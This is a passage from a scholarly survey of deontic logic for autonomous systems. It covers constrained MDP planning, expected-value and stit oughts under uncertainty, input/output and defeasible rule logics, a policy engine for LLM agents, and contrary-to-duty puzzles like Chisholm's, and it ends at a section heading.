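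The claim that every change keeps the constraint satisfied fails in some cases. Suppose an agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.5. Its first move leads to a state s with probability 0.6 and to a dead end otherwise. From s, a careful action reaches the target with probability 0.9, and a higher-reward action does so with probability 0.5. The careful policy succeeds with probability 0.54. Step 2 accepts the higher-reward action because 0.5 meets the threshold at s, but the probability of reaching the target from the initial state then falls to 0.3. Checking the probability from the initial state before accepting each change would repair the method.

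The experiments used two MDPs small enough to find the best permissible policy by trying every policy. In the first, which has four states, the agent had to reach a target state with probability at least 0.4. The algorithm found the best policy by changing the action in two states, which raised the expected reward from 69.98 to 71.05 and the probability of reaching the target from 0.44 to 1.

The second MDP models a robot on a grid with six positions, one of them hazardous. The robot had to reach a goal with probability at least 0.3. Starting from a policy worth 14.64, the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.03, although the best permissible policy was worth 78.71. The starting policy was one change away from the best, but the algorithm made an improvement at a different state first and then could not find a better policy by changing one state at a time.

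Occasional random choices can help the algorithm escape from such traps. Under a stricter constraint, which required avoiding the hazard until reaching a goal with probability at least 0.85, the value in one successful run fell slightly, from 149.71 to 149.53, before reaching the optimum of 168.42. But even at the best rate of random choice, 0.4, only 42 of 100 runs found the optimum. The reported run times on a laptop were between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, but they are a poor guide to run times on systems with many thousands of states, because the algorithm has to revisit every state to confirm that it has finished.

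A robot that stops at 26.03 still satisfies the constraint, but carries out its mission less well than it could. For a safety rule, that is better than violating the constraint to carry out the mission more fully.

### Can a duty correct the reward it comes from?

A designer may get the reward wrong. Suppose the designer of the update system forgets about outages and gives every deployment a value of 10. Testing is worth at most 6, so the system ought to deploy no matter how likely a fault is. Under the translation, an agent's obligations are whatever its optimal policies bring about, so an agent that maximises a bad reward can never violate an obligation derived from that reward.

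Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer a partial answer. They maintain that choosing a utility function implicitly embeds ethical and social values, which need to be made explicit. The logic can help with this, because a designer who expects the system to have a duty to keep the chance of an outage below 0.05 can check whether that duty follows from the reward. If it does not, something is wrong with the reward. This check is useful, but its standard comes from the designer's expectations, not from the reward.

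Makarova and Abbas go further and separate the mission from the norms. Their example is a home-care robot whose mission reward favours finishing three tasks quickly: reminding someone to take medication, helping them shower and making breakfast. The norms are that breakfast should follow the shower on most days, that medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. Designing a reward that balances speed against these norms is "full of pitfalls", so they state the norms as formulas and let the robot maximise its mission reward only within them. Similarly, an update system with a separate limit on outages would have to respect that limit even if its mission reward did not account for outages.

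This answers the practical objection but creates a theoretical problem. In EAU, duties are supposed to come from maximising value, so the norms should correspond to a second, implicit reward that is highest for exactly the policies that comply. Makarova and Abbas never construct such a reward, and one may not exist. Earlier work showed that no reward attached to single steps can capture certain LTL requirements, and they suspect that the same is true of PCTL. One could instead attach values to whole histories, but choosing those values would again require a formula. They acknowledge this circularity, which "seems to obviate the need for specifying a deontic utility altogether".

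For example, the outage limit by itself treats deploying and testing as equally acceptable when p is at least 0.95, and only testing as acceptable when p is lower. If the designer fixes the values of the histories, the difference in expected value between the two actions is a linear function of p. To match the limit, this difference would have to be zero from 0.95 to 1 but not below 0.95, which is impossible for a linear function. The values would therefore have to change with p, and the designer would have to consult the limit to know how to change them.

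The separated theory is thus closer than its name suggests to the view of obligation as avoiding marked violations. A formula determines which policies are acceptable, much as Kanger's constant determined which worlds were acceptable, and expected value only chooses among the acceptable policies. The norms do not come from the reward, so they can correct for a reward that favors unacceptable policies.

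### What the agent can know

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, and Makarova and Abbas leave models without this assumption to future work. Much of the uncertainty that matters in practice concerns facts that are already settled. The running example stipulated that the soundness of the update depends on later conditions. Suppose instead that the code either already contains the fault or does not, and that the system cannot tell which. If the code is sound, the update is sound in every open history at m0, and deploying dominates. If the code is faulty, testing dominates. The dominance ought then gives the system a definite duty, but the system cannot know whether that duty is to deploy or to test.

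Three betting puzzles make the difficulty precise. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, developed a logic that addresses them, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe the puzzles in detail. Someone places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. The puzzles differ in what the agent gets for refraining:

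- €5 for refraining: if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is best, and if it shows tails, betting on tails is best. Either way the agent ought to gamble, and can work this out without seeing the coin. So the agent knows that it ought to gamble, though it may lose everything by doing so.
- €10 for refraining: refraining is as good as a correct bet and carries no risk. But whichever way the coin lies, the correct bet is also optimal, so the agent has no duty to refrain.
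- Nothing for refraining: the agent knows that it ought to win but has no way of knowingly doing so. "Ought" no longer implies "can" in the sense that matters to someone making a decision.

The first puzzle is a new form of the gambling problem. Dominance solved the original version because the coin had not yet landed, so both results counted as states to compare. Here the coin has already landed, and only the actual result counts under dominance.

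Horty and Pacuit address this problem by introducing action types. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are different sets of histories, but actions of the same repeatable type. An agent that cannot see the coin can choose a type without knowing which particular action will result. Duties can then depend on the results of a type of action at every moment the agent cannot rule out.

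Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object to two of its technical requirements. First, the agent's knowledge must be about moments alone, not moments paired with histories, so the models cannot represent an agent's knowledge of which action it is performing. Second, moments that the agent cannot tell apart must offer the same types, and expressing this condition in the logic would take infinitely many axioms.

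Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, had already proposed an alternative that distinguishes an objective "ought" from a subjective one. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought. The subjective ought compares actions, together with their counterparts, at all the moments that the agent cannot distinguish. One action is subjectively better than another if it is at least as good at every such moment and the reverse is not true.

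| Payment for refraining | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | gamble | no duty either to gamble or to refrain |
| €10 | no duty to refrain | refrain |
| €0 | win | gamble, but no duty to win |

In the last case, refraining yields nothing whichever side the coin shows, while each bet might win, so the agent subjectively ought to place a bet. It has no subjective duty to win, because neither bet guarantees a win at both moments. If an agent subjectively ought to do something, it can knowingly do it.

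The subjective ought still ignores probabilities. If the agent is 90% sure that the coin shows heads, betting on heads has an expected value of €9, compared with €5 for refraining, but the first row of the table stays the same. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) therefore adds a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. An action's expected value is the average value of the histories in the action and its counterparts, weighted by how probable the agent takes each history to be. The agent has a belief-based duty to ensure a result if all the actions with the highest expected value, and their counterparts, guarantee it.

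Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist has to decide whether to anaesthetise a patient for urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly otherwise. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong and the anaesthetist does not find out. Successful anaesthesia has value 1, withholding the anaesthetic has value 0, and the patient's death has value −1. With nine-to-one odds on an empty stomach, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.8, so the three oughts diverge:

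- objectively, the anaesthetist ought to withhold the anaesthetic;
- subjectively, there is no duty either way, because neither option is at least as good in both of the situations that the anaesthetist cannot tell apart;
- on the belief-based ought, the anaesthetist ought to give the anaesthetic, and knows this.

The anaesthetist causes the patient's death. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen argue that the belief-based duty, together with the anaesthetist's ignorance, should in principle be a good reason to excuse the act. Their logic can also express what the anaesthetist would have believed after learning that the patient had eaten. It takes conditional probability as basic, so an agent can revise its beliefs even after learning something it had assigned probability zero.

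An excuse of this kind is weak if the beliefs behind it are poorly justified. The anaesthetist had good reason to trust the chart, but the formal definition doesn't require this. Someone who had never looked at the chart could have the same probabilities and hence the same duty. Suppose the update system believes that its updates are sound with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.3. It ought to test given the true figure, but it ought to deploy given its own beliefs. An operator who wants to prevent outages needs the first verdict. An investigator who asks whether the system made a reasonable choice needs the second, and also needs to know where the 0.9 came from.

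## Obligation as the output of explicit rules

Every account so far derives obligations from something attached to worlds, such as a ranking, a violation marker or a set of values. But an operator usually starts with a document, which may contain the rules "test every update before deploying it" and "in an emergency, an update may go out untested" but no mention of histories. *Norm-based* deontic logic starts from such rules and derives obligations from the ones that apply. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), its central question is which of the explicitly given norms apply to the given facts.

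### Why start from rules?

The oldest argument for treating obligations as the output of explicit rules is that commands are neither true nor false. The command "Test the update!" therefore cannot be true at a world or serve as a premise in an ordinary inference. The statement "according to the operator's rules, the system ought to test the update" does have a truth value, which depends on the rules. Jørgen Jørgensen raised this difficulty for the logic of norms in 1938. David Makinson later complained that deontic logicians "blithely assign truth values to norms in possible worlds", in a passage quoted in *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008).

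This argument alone does not rule out possible-worlds semantics, because a defender can read Op as a statement about norms, and such statements have truth values. The two approaches agree in simple cases. Van der Torre and Hansen consider a consistent set of unconditional commands and count whatever follows logically from their content as obligatory, which yields SDL.

The stronger argument is that possible worlds can show what a rulebook requires but not the rules themselves. Suppose one rulebook always requires testing and another requires it except in an emergency. As long as no emergency is possible, the same histories are acceptable under both. A ranking that included emergencies could represent the difference. But someone would have to apply the rules to construct it, and an auditor could not tell from it which rule to cite.

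*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) reports Eugenio Bulygin's observation that once a higher authority explicitly permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. A weak permission, by contrast, ends with any new prohibition.

### Input/output logic

Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x ought to be the case". The pair has no truth value. Given a set G of norms and a set A of facts, the simplest version computes the obligations in three steps:

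1. Find everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. For each norm (a, x) in G, collect x if a is among the results of step 1.
3. Find everything that follows logically from what step 2 collected.

The result is the output, and Ox is true if and only if x is in it.

For example, suppose the norms are (outage, notify) and (notify, record), where the second requires a record of every notice, and the only fact is that there is an outage. Step 2 collects "notify", so the system ought to notify its operator. It does not collect "record", because the system has not yet notified anyone. The outage itself is not in the output either, so the logic avoids Thomason's consequence that whatever is settled ought to be so. Ross's puzzle remains, since step 3 yields a duty to notify the operator or delete the logs.

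Two additions make the logic stronger. Reusable output treats obligations as further inputs, so the system in the example also ought to keep a record. Reasoning by cases applies when the facts leave open which of several conditions holds. If a disk fault and a network fault each require a notice, the system ought to give notice even when it knows only that one of the two has occurred. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) sets out the four standard systems, which have neither addition, either one alone, or both.

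Combining reasoning by cases with reusable output can produce strange duties. Suppose the rules are to deploy an update if the system has tested it, and to warn the operator if the system has not. The only given fact is that the system has not warned the operator. If the update is untested, the system ought to warn the operator, and reusable output then treats the warning as given, which contradicts the fact. Only the case of a tested update remains, so the system ought to deploy, even though the update may never have been tested. Van der Torre and Hansen call this pattern "ghostly contraposition" and conclude that we seem to have to choose between the two additions.

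Input/output logic can also represent the conflict that violation markers left unresolved, between the rule to notify the operator and the rule against sending the customers' data that the notice contains. The method is to find the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Here there are two, each containing one of the rules. We can then define obligation in either of two ways:

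- Boldly: x is obligatory if at least one of these sets yields it. The system ought to notify, and it also ought not to send the data, but it has no duty to do both.
- Cautiously: x is obligatory only if all of these sets yield it. The system ought either to notify or to withhold the data.

If the operator ranks the notice rule higher, we can keep only the set that contains it, and the system ought to notify. Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that this method does not always settle a conflict, because some requirements may be incomparable or equally weighty. Defining the preferred sets is also difficult, and not all published proposals succeed.

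### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic builds priorities between rules into each derivation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines a theory as facts, rules and a superiority relation that determines which rule prevails when two conflict. If a is a fact, then by default the rule a ⇒O x makes x obligatory, and the rule a ⇒P x explicitly permits x.

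Deriving an obligation to do x requires an applicable rule that makes x obligatory. Every rule for the opposite must be inapplicable or defeated by a stronger applicable rule for x. If the opposing rule is a permission, only an obligation rule can defeat it. Deriving an explicit permission works similarly, except that only obligation rules can oppose it, so a code can explicitly permit both x and its opposite.

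We can now add two rules to the running example:

- r1: update ⇒O test
- r2: update, emergency ⇒P ¬test

Let r2 be stronger than r1. Without an emergency, only r1 applies, so the system ought to test the update. In an emergency, both rules apply. We cannot derive a duty to test, because r2 opposes it and no rule defeats r2. We can derive a permission not to test, because only r1 opposes it, and r2 defeats r1. The system may therefore deploy the update untested, though it may still test it.

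| Emergency? | Stronger rule | Duty to test | Explicit permission not to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either or neither | yes | no |
| yes | r2, the emergency rule | no | yes |
| yes | neither | no | no |
| yes | r1, the testing rule | yes | no |

In the third row the rules block each other, so the system has no duty to test. This gives it a weak permission to skip the test, but not an explicit one. The type of rule also matters. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign allows them. If we write the exception as a stronger obligation rule, drivers who see the sign must make a U-turn. Similarly, an emergency rule of the form ⇒O would require the system to skip the test.

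Maximizing expected value would give a different result in an emergency. If delay subtracted four more points than usual, testing would be worth 2 with a sound update and 1 with a faulty one. Deploying and, if necessary, notifying would be worth 10 and 1 respectively, so the system would have a duty to deploy whenever there was any chance that the update was sound. The emergency rule requires no such numbers and leaves the choice to the system, but it gives the same permission whether the chance of a fault is 1% or 99%.

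### Governatori's argument against temporal logic

If obligations come from rules, it may seem enough to translate the rules into temporal logic and check a system against the result. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that this works for real legal norms. The example is a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
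2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information but doesn't make it permitted, so the company had no permission to collect medical information either and broke section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

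Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. A prohibition applies at every moment, so Governatori writes "A is forbidden" as G¬A. Permission is the dual of obligation, just as F is the dual of G, so "A is permitted" becomes FA.

The defence in section 2 needs a condition like "A is forbidden and A happens", but G¬A ∧ A is a contradiction. Governatori therefore defines a connective ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true on a path if A never happens, or if A happens at some state and B happens at that state or later. The Act then becomes:

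- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B). Without a court order, A must not happen, or B must make up for it.
- N2: C → FA. With a court order, A is permitted.
- N3: G¬A → G¬D. If A is forbidden, so is D.
- N4: FA → FD. If A is permitted, so is D.

On the company's path, C is always false, A and D are true at the first state, and B is true at the second. N1 is true because B follows A, and N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because its condition, that A never happens, is false. N4 is true because D happens. The path satisfies all four formulas, so it counts as compliant even though the company broke the law.

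The error is clearest in N3, where "A never happens" represents "A is forbidden". When the company breaks the ban on A, the condition becomes false, so the ban on D no longer applies.

Governatori concludes that LTL might not be suitable for representing norms, but concedes that the example refutes only one encoding. One could instead list the lawful paths and write formulas that fit them. Governatori considers this useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and a system checked against formulas derived from its own lawful paths would always pass. Governatori also conjectures that the problem affects any logic in which "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", if states with an excused violation count as legal.

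Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reject the premise that "permitted" can mean "will eventually happen". They drop N1–N4 and classify the paths directly:

| Path | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

Every path satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's path is violating, because D happens without a court order. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a survey by the same authors, repeats the reply.

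The reply shows that LTL can distinguish lawful from unlawful paths in this example. It also answers the objection that the checking is uninformative, since the formulas come from the Act and a system can violate them. But Governatori is right that someone must do legal reasoning before writing the formulas. The formulas do not represent permission, so whoever wrote them had to work out that only a court order permits collecting personal information, and put C wherever that permission mattered. If Parliament added consent as a second ground, someone would have to redo this reasoning.

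In defeasible deontic logic, a permission can be a condition of a rule, so we can write section 3 as a ban on D and a stronger rule that permits D if A is permitted. Without a court order we cannot derive the permission for A, so the ban on D stands whether or not the company destroys the personal information. If consent became a second ground for permitting A, we would need to add only one rule. Input/output logic has more difficulty with section 3 because its conditions are ordinary propositions. Pigozzi and van der Torre list norms like this among its challenges.

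### A policy engine for AI agents

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply explicit rules to agents driven by large language models. Their system, AgenticRei, intercepts the agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents. A logic engine outside the language model evaluates each of them against the organisation's policies. Besides permissions and prohibitions, the policies can contain:

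- obligations that follow an action, such as notifying the chief information security officer;
- dispensations, which waive an obligation in specific circumstances;
- rules of precedence for policies that conflict.

The engine can also reason about classes, so that a policy on health data covers each type of health data. One component tracks obligations and another keeps an audit log. For the update system, the engine would intercept the call that deploys an update, and in an emergency a dispensation could waive the duty to test.

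Joshi, Finin and colleagues argue that established policy languages such as XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permission and prohibition. They support this with examples of security and privacy constraints that they say engines for these languages mostly cannot express. The examples are good evidence of what their own policy language can express, but they don't show how well it governs agents, including how often its engine would miss a violation or block a legitimate action.

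Stating which rules take priority is only part of working out what is obligatory. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, 2026) describes software that uses language models to translate institutional policies into a machine-readable form. The software records which rules override others, but relies on other software to work out what follows.

### What rules leave out, and how hybrids supply it

In an emergency, the update system's rules permit it to skip the test but forbid it from causing an outage. The transition system shows that deploying may cause an outage and that testing prevents one, but nothing in the rules connects the two. A rule engine that receives only the current facts therefore cannot show that the permitted action may lead to a breach of another rule. A cautious system that took these effects into account would never use its permission to skip the test unless the operator also relaxed the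 ban on outages.

Makinson acknowledged that his representation of norms "abstracts entirely from the question of time". He illustrated the difficulty with an example from Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1000 and ought to pay, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. With reusable output, Peter already ought to give a receipt, although John may never pay. Pigozzi and van der Torre avoid this by letting each agent chain only its own duties. This gives the right answer here but does not represent the history in which John fails to pay.

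Hybrid theories combine rules with possible worlds. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), each new norm changes a ranking of worlds by how ideal they are, so the ranking comes from the rules rather than from the modeller. A second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, handles exceptions, because a norm compares only the most normal worlds to which it applies.

Alechina and colleagues' survey describes norms that specify a triggering condition, a deadline and a sanction. Whether a state violates such a norm depends on the path that led to it.

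Other hybrids place the rules inside a decision process. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a supervisor translates the agent's current state and the norms into a defeasible theory and removes the actions that do not comply. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) looks further ahead by embedding the norms in an MDP to find the best the agent can do given all of them, even if they conflict.

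In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule bans the cube from the centre cell, but a stronger rule permits it to enter while a sign is green. Before each push, the planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long. A learned model predicts where each push will leave the cube, and the planner discards any push whose predicted result is illegal.

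Over 400 runs, this planner kept the cube out of illegal cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without the rules. Most failures came from errors in estimating the cube's position. The planner avoided illegal cells 93% of the time when given the true positions, and 88.7% of the time with a 4 cm safety margin around the estimated position. Applying the rules took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

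The planner's tree is narrower than a tree of open histories because the model predicts only one outcome for each push. If an update could be sound or faulty, such a planner would predict one of the two and leave the other out of its tree.

The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on how a rule is turned into a test of compliance. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs for the ban on the centre cell alone. The planner complied in 65.5% of runs when no part of the cube was allowed to cross the cell at any time, but in 97.8% when the test considered only the position of the cube's centre while the cube was at rest. Another rule required the robot to move the cube out of the cell if the cube was there illegally. This duty arose 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the cell at all.

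## What is owed after a violation, and how duties carry forward

The robot's duty to push the cube out of a cell it should not have entered is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once the robot has violated another duty. So is the duty to notify an operator of an outage, or to apologise for breaking a promise. To make sense of these duties, a theory has to treat some wrong situations as better than others.

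### Chisholm's puzzle

The standard test is Roderick Chisholm's set of four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. A formal version should preserve both properties. SDL has two ways to write a conditional duty, O(p → q) and p → Oq, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines three ways of using these forms. Let g mean that Jones goes and t mean that he tells his neighbours he is coming.

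| | Following Chisholm's wording | O outside both conditionals | O inside both conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought to go | Og | Og | Og |
| If he goes, he ought to tell | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → Ot |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O¬t |
| He doesn't go | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |
| Result | inconsistent | the duty not to tell follows from Og | the duty to tell follows from ¬g |

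In the first column, Og and O(g → t) give Ot by axiom K, while ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t by modus ponens. Axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t. In the second column, g entails ¬g → ¬t, so Og already entails O(¬g → ¬t). Og also entails O(¬g → t), so a formula of this form doesn't distinguish a duty not to tell from a duty to tell. In the third column, ¬g makes g → Ot true whatever t stands for.

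Dropping axiom D does not fix the first column, because Ot and O¬t together still make everything obligatory. SDL would also still combine a duty to keep a promise with a duty to apologise for breaking it, much as it would the two duties about the dog food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this the pragmatic oddity.

A better account of conditionals won't solve Chisholm's paradox on its own. In *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, Saint-Croix and Thomason construct a version without any "if". Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not go, so he ought to tell them he is not going to help. It is just as odd to combine these duties and say that he ought to help them and tell them he is not going to. They explain that "he will not go" removes some of the possibilities that the speaker treats as open.

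### Two kinds of detachment

Using O(q/p) for "if p, it is obligatory that q", there are two ways to obtain an unconditional duty:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q/p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q/p), infer Oq.

Chisholm's sentences show that deontic and factual detachment cannot both hold without restriction, though each seems reasonable. Jones ought to go, so deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming, but he does not go, so factual detachment gives him a duty not to tell them.

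Defenders of factual detachment reply that the duty to tell describes only what Jones should do in ideal circumstances. That reply works less well for James Forrester's example, in which a man ought not to kill his mother but, if he does kill her, ought to do it gently. Suppose he will kill her tomorrow, though he could still refrain. Unrestricted factual detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently. Since killing her gently entails killing her, SDL adds a duty to kill her.

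Defenders of deontic detachment use a two-place operator like Hansson's. On this account, Jones ought to go and tell even if he doesn't go, because he does both in the best worlds. But it is then unclear what purpose the conditional duty not to tell serves, if nobody can ever apply it. Van Eck called this the dilemma of commitment and detachment: a conditional duty that never leads to an unconditional one is hard to take seriously, but unrestricted detachment makes consistent sets of duties contradictory.

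A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, so that Oq follows from □p and O(q/p). If obligation is truth on the best open histories, this rule is valid, because when p is settled, the best open histories with p are the same as the best open histories overall. The rule also cannot clash with deontic detachment at any one moment, because once it is settled that Jones will not go, he no longer has a duty to go.

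### Letting time decide

Under this compromise, the two duties apply at different times. *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic* credits Patricia Greenspan with an early attempt to solve Chisholm's puzzle by asking when each "ought" holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see this friend on Saturdays. On Monday you ought to keep the promise, so you ought not to apologise on Saturday. By the end of Friday it is settled that you have broken the promise, so you ought to apologise on Saturday. You never have both duties at the same time, so the pragmatic oddity does not arise.

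The derivation also needs the premise that "If you break the promise, you ought to apologise" is true on Friday as well as on Monday, because its truth on one day doesn't imply its truth on the other. If a modeller specifies only Monday's conditional duties, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to apologise.

Saint-Croix and Thomason use a card game with payoffs to show how the best choice can change after a mistake. A queen lies on the left and a two on the right, and Jones chooses a card in each of two rounds.

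| First choice | Then the queen | Then the two |
|---|---|---|
| queen | $500 | $0 |
| two | $250 | $350 |

At the start, Jones ought to choose the queen. If he chooses the two, he ought to choose the two again, since $350 is more than $250. Each piece of advice is right when it applies, but choosing the queen first and the two second would leave him with nothing.

Requiring the condition to be settled may be too strict, however. Bartha (1993), in *Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency*, combines stit with a violation marker. An agent ought to see to it that A if it is settled that there is a violation unless the agent does so. On this analysis, Chisholm's sentences are consistent and independent. A conditional duty yields an unconditional one when its condition is true and the agent cannot prevent it. This covers past actions, rain and the simultaneous choices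 of other people, but not the agent's own present choices when there is an alternative. Forrester's murderer can still refrain from killing, so he never acquires an unconditional duty to kill gently.

Suppose the system in the running example ought to guarantee that it tests the update if the update is faulty. Both of its actions at m0 leave a fault possible, so only testing provides this guarantee. Bartha's definition therefore gives the system an unconditional duty to test, even on the histories where the update is sound.

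The account has trouble with duties that fall due before the violation. In an example Bartha takes from Héctor-Neri Castañeda, if Mary will not open the office by 9:00, she must report this by 8:45. At 8:45 she is at home with a sick child and does not intend to leave, but she could still get there in time. Whether the office opens by 9:00 is still within her control, so the duty to report does not detach. By the time it is beyond her control, the deadline for reporting has passed.

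Chisholm's own example has this structure, since Jones would tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out. On the temporal account, while Jones can still go, he ought to go and to tell them he is coming. Thomason could defend this as advice to Jones, who should not treat his own probable failure as fixed. This answer is less useful to an engineer who wants a system to give an hour's warning whenever it is going to miss a deadline. Bartha suggests evaluating whole strategies instead of single choices, but does not work out the definition.

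### When both duties concern the same time

The temporal answer also fails when there is no interval between the violation and the response to it. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use the example of a holiday cottage that must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Suppose the cottage has a green fence. This is already settled for the present instant, so it is too late to follow either rule now. The owner could have no fence tomorrow, so the duty for tomorrow is to have none. The owner therefore never has an unconditional duty to have a white fence, even though a white fence is plainly less bad than a green one. Forrester's example raises the same difficulty, because killing and killing gently are one act.

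Prakken and Sergot conclude that a contrary-to-duty obligation is relative to a context that people take for granted when deciding what to do. The context need not be settled, and whoever makes the rules may still forbid it. For example, the rule that any fence must be white describes the least bad of the worlds that have a fence. Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express this because it has only two grades of world, so it cannot rank the bad ones.

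They also insist that violating a duty does not cancel it. Suppose a third rule permits a fence if the cottage is by the sea. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has broken no rule. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has followed the rule about colour but must still pay any fine for having a fence.

This distinction matters for theories based on explicit rules. Given Chisholm's three norms and the fact that Jones does not go, the simplest input/output logic yields a duty to go and a duty not to tell. This output is consistent but combines the two duties, as in the pragmatic oddity. With reusable output, the duty to go triggers the duty to tell, and the output becomes contradictory. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) avoids the contradiction by requiring duties to be consistent with the facts. But because Jones does not go, the duty to go then disappears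 from the output, and the logic needs some other record that he violated it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) similarly avoids the puzzle by treating norms as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, separates "ought" sentences that state rules from those that express judgments about a case, which at least allows a rule to remain in force when the best advice has changed.

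Another approach distinguishes two kinds of obligation, ideal and actual. In a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. This handles timeless cases such as the fence. One objection, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two should guide action. If both should, nobody can follow both, since they require opposite things. Work on such logics continues, for example in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026).

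Ranking worlds makes the fence rules consistent but does not settle which other duties still apply after a violation. Prakken and Sergot imagine a code that forbids killing and forbids offering anyone a cigarette, but adds that if you kill, you should offer a cigarette first. One can read the last rule as improving a terrible situation, or as conflicting with the cigarette ban, which the killing gives no reason to lift. Similarly, an outage does not obviously suspend a rule against sending customers' data. Prakken and Sergot argue that ordinary preference orderings do not capture when such a duty carries over.

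### How many grades do choices over time need?

The objection to having only two grades also applies to stit. Horty gives each history a single value and thinks this suits duties of repair, because complying after a violation can be the best remaining option and still be worse than never having violated the duty. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) examines whether 0 and 1 are enough for such values. Using only two values instead of all the real numbers makes a difference when the language has temporal operators, although Murakami showed in 2005 that it makes none without them, since the same axioms are complete for both.

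In van Berkel's example, John and Paul each ought to try to work things out. If they succeed, each ought to thank the other later, and if they fail, each ought to get help from friends later. It must be possible to violate every one of these duties. Representing the story takes more than two values, but four are enough, with 4 and 3 assigned to histories on which they work things out and 2 and 1 to the rest.

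The reason is easiest to see with one agent who can comply or violate. If complying strongly dominates violating, every history after compliance is at least as good as every history after the violation. Suppose the only values are 0 and 1. If some history after compliance has value 0, every history after the violation must too. So either all histories after compliance are worth 1, or all histories after the violation are worth 0. When all the remaining histories have the same value, no later choice is better than any other, so the agent cannot violate any later duty. The model can therefore contain violable duties after compliance or after a violation, but not both. Van Berkel extends the argument to several agents.

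Two values can still represent part of the outage case. If h3, the history with silence, has the value 0 and every other history has the value 1, then testing dominates deploying at m0, and notifying dominates silence at m1. But under these values, an outage followed by a notice counts as no worse than no outage, and nothing the system does after testing could violate a duty.

Assigning new values at each moment avoids the impossibility, since the best remaining choice can always receive a 1, but the model then no longer shows that a notified outage is worse than a tested update. Van Berkel accepts that adding time does not solve every contrary-to-duty problem, and treats timeless cases separately with explicit rules.

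### Does an unmet duty carry forward?

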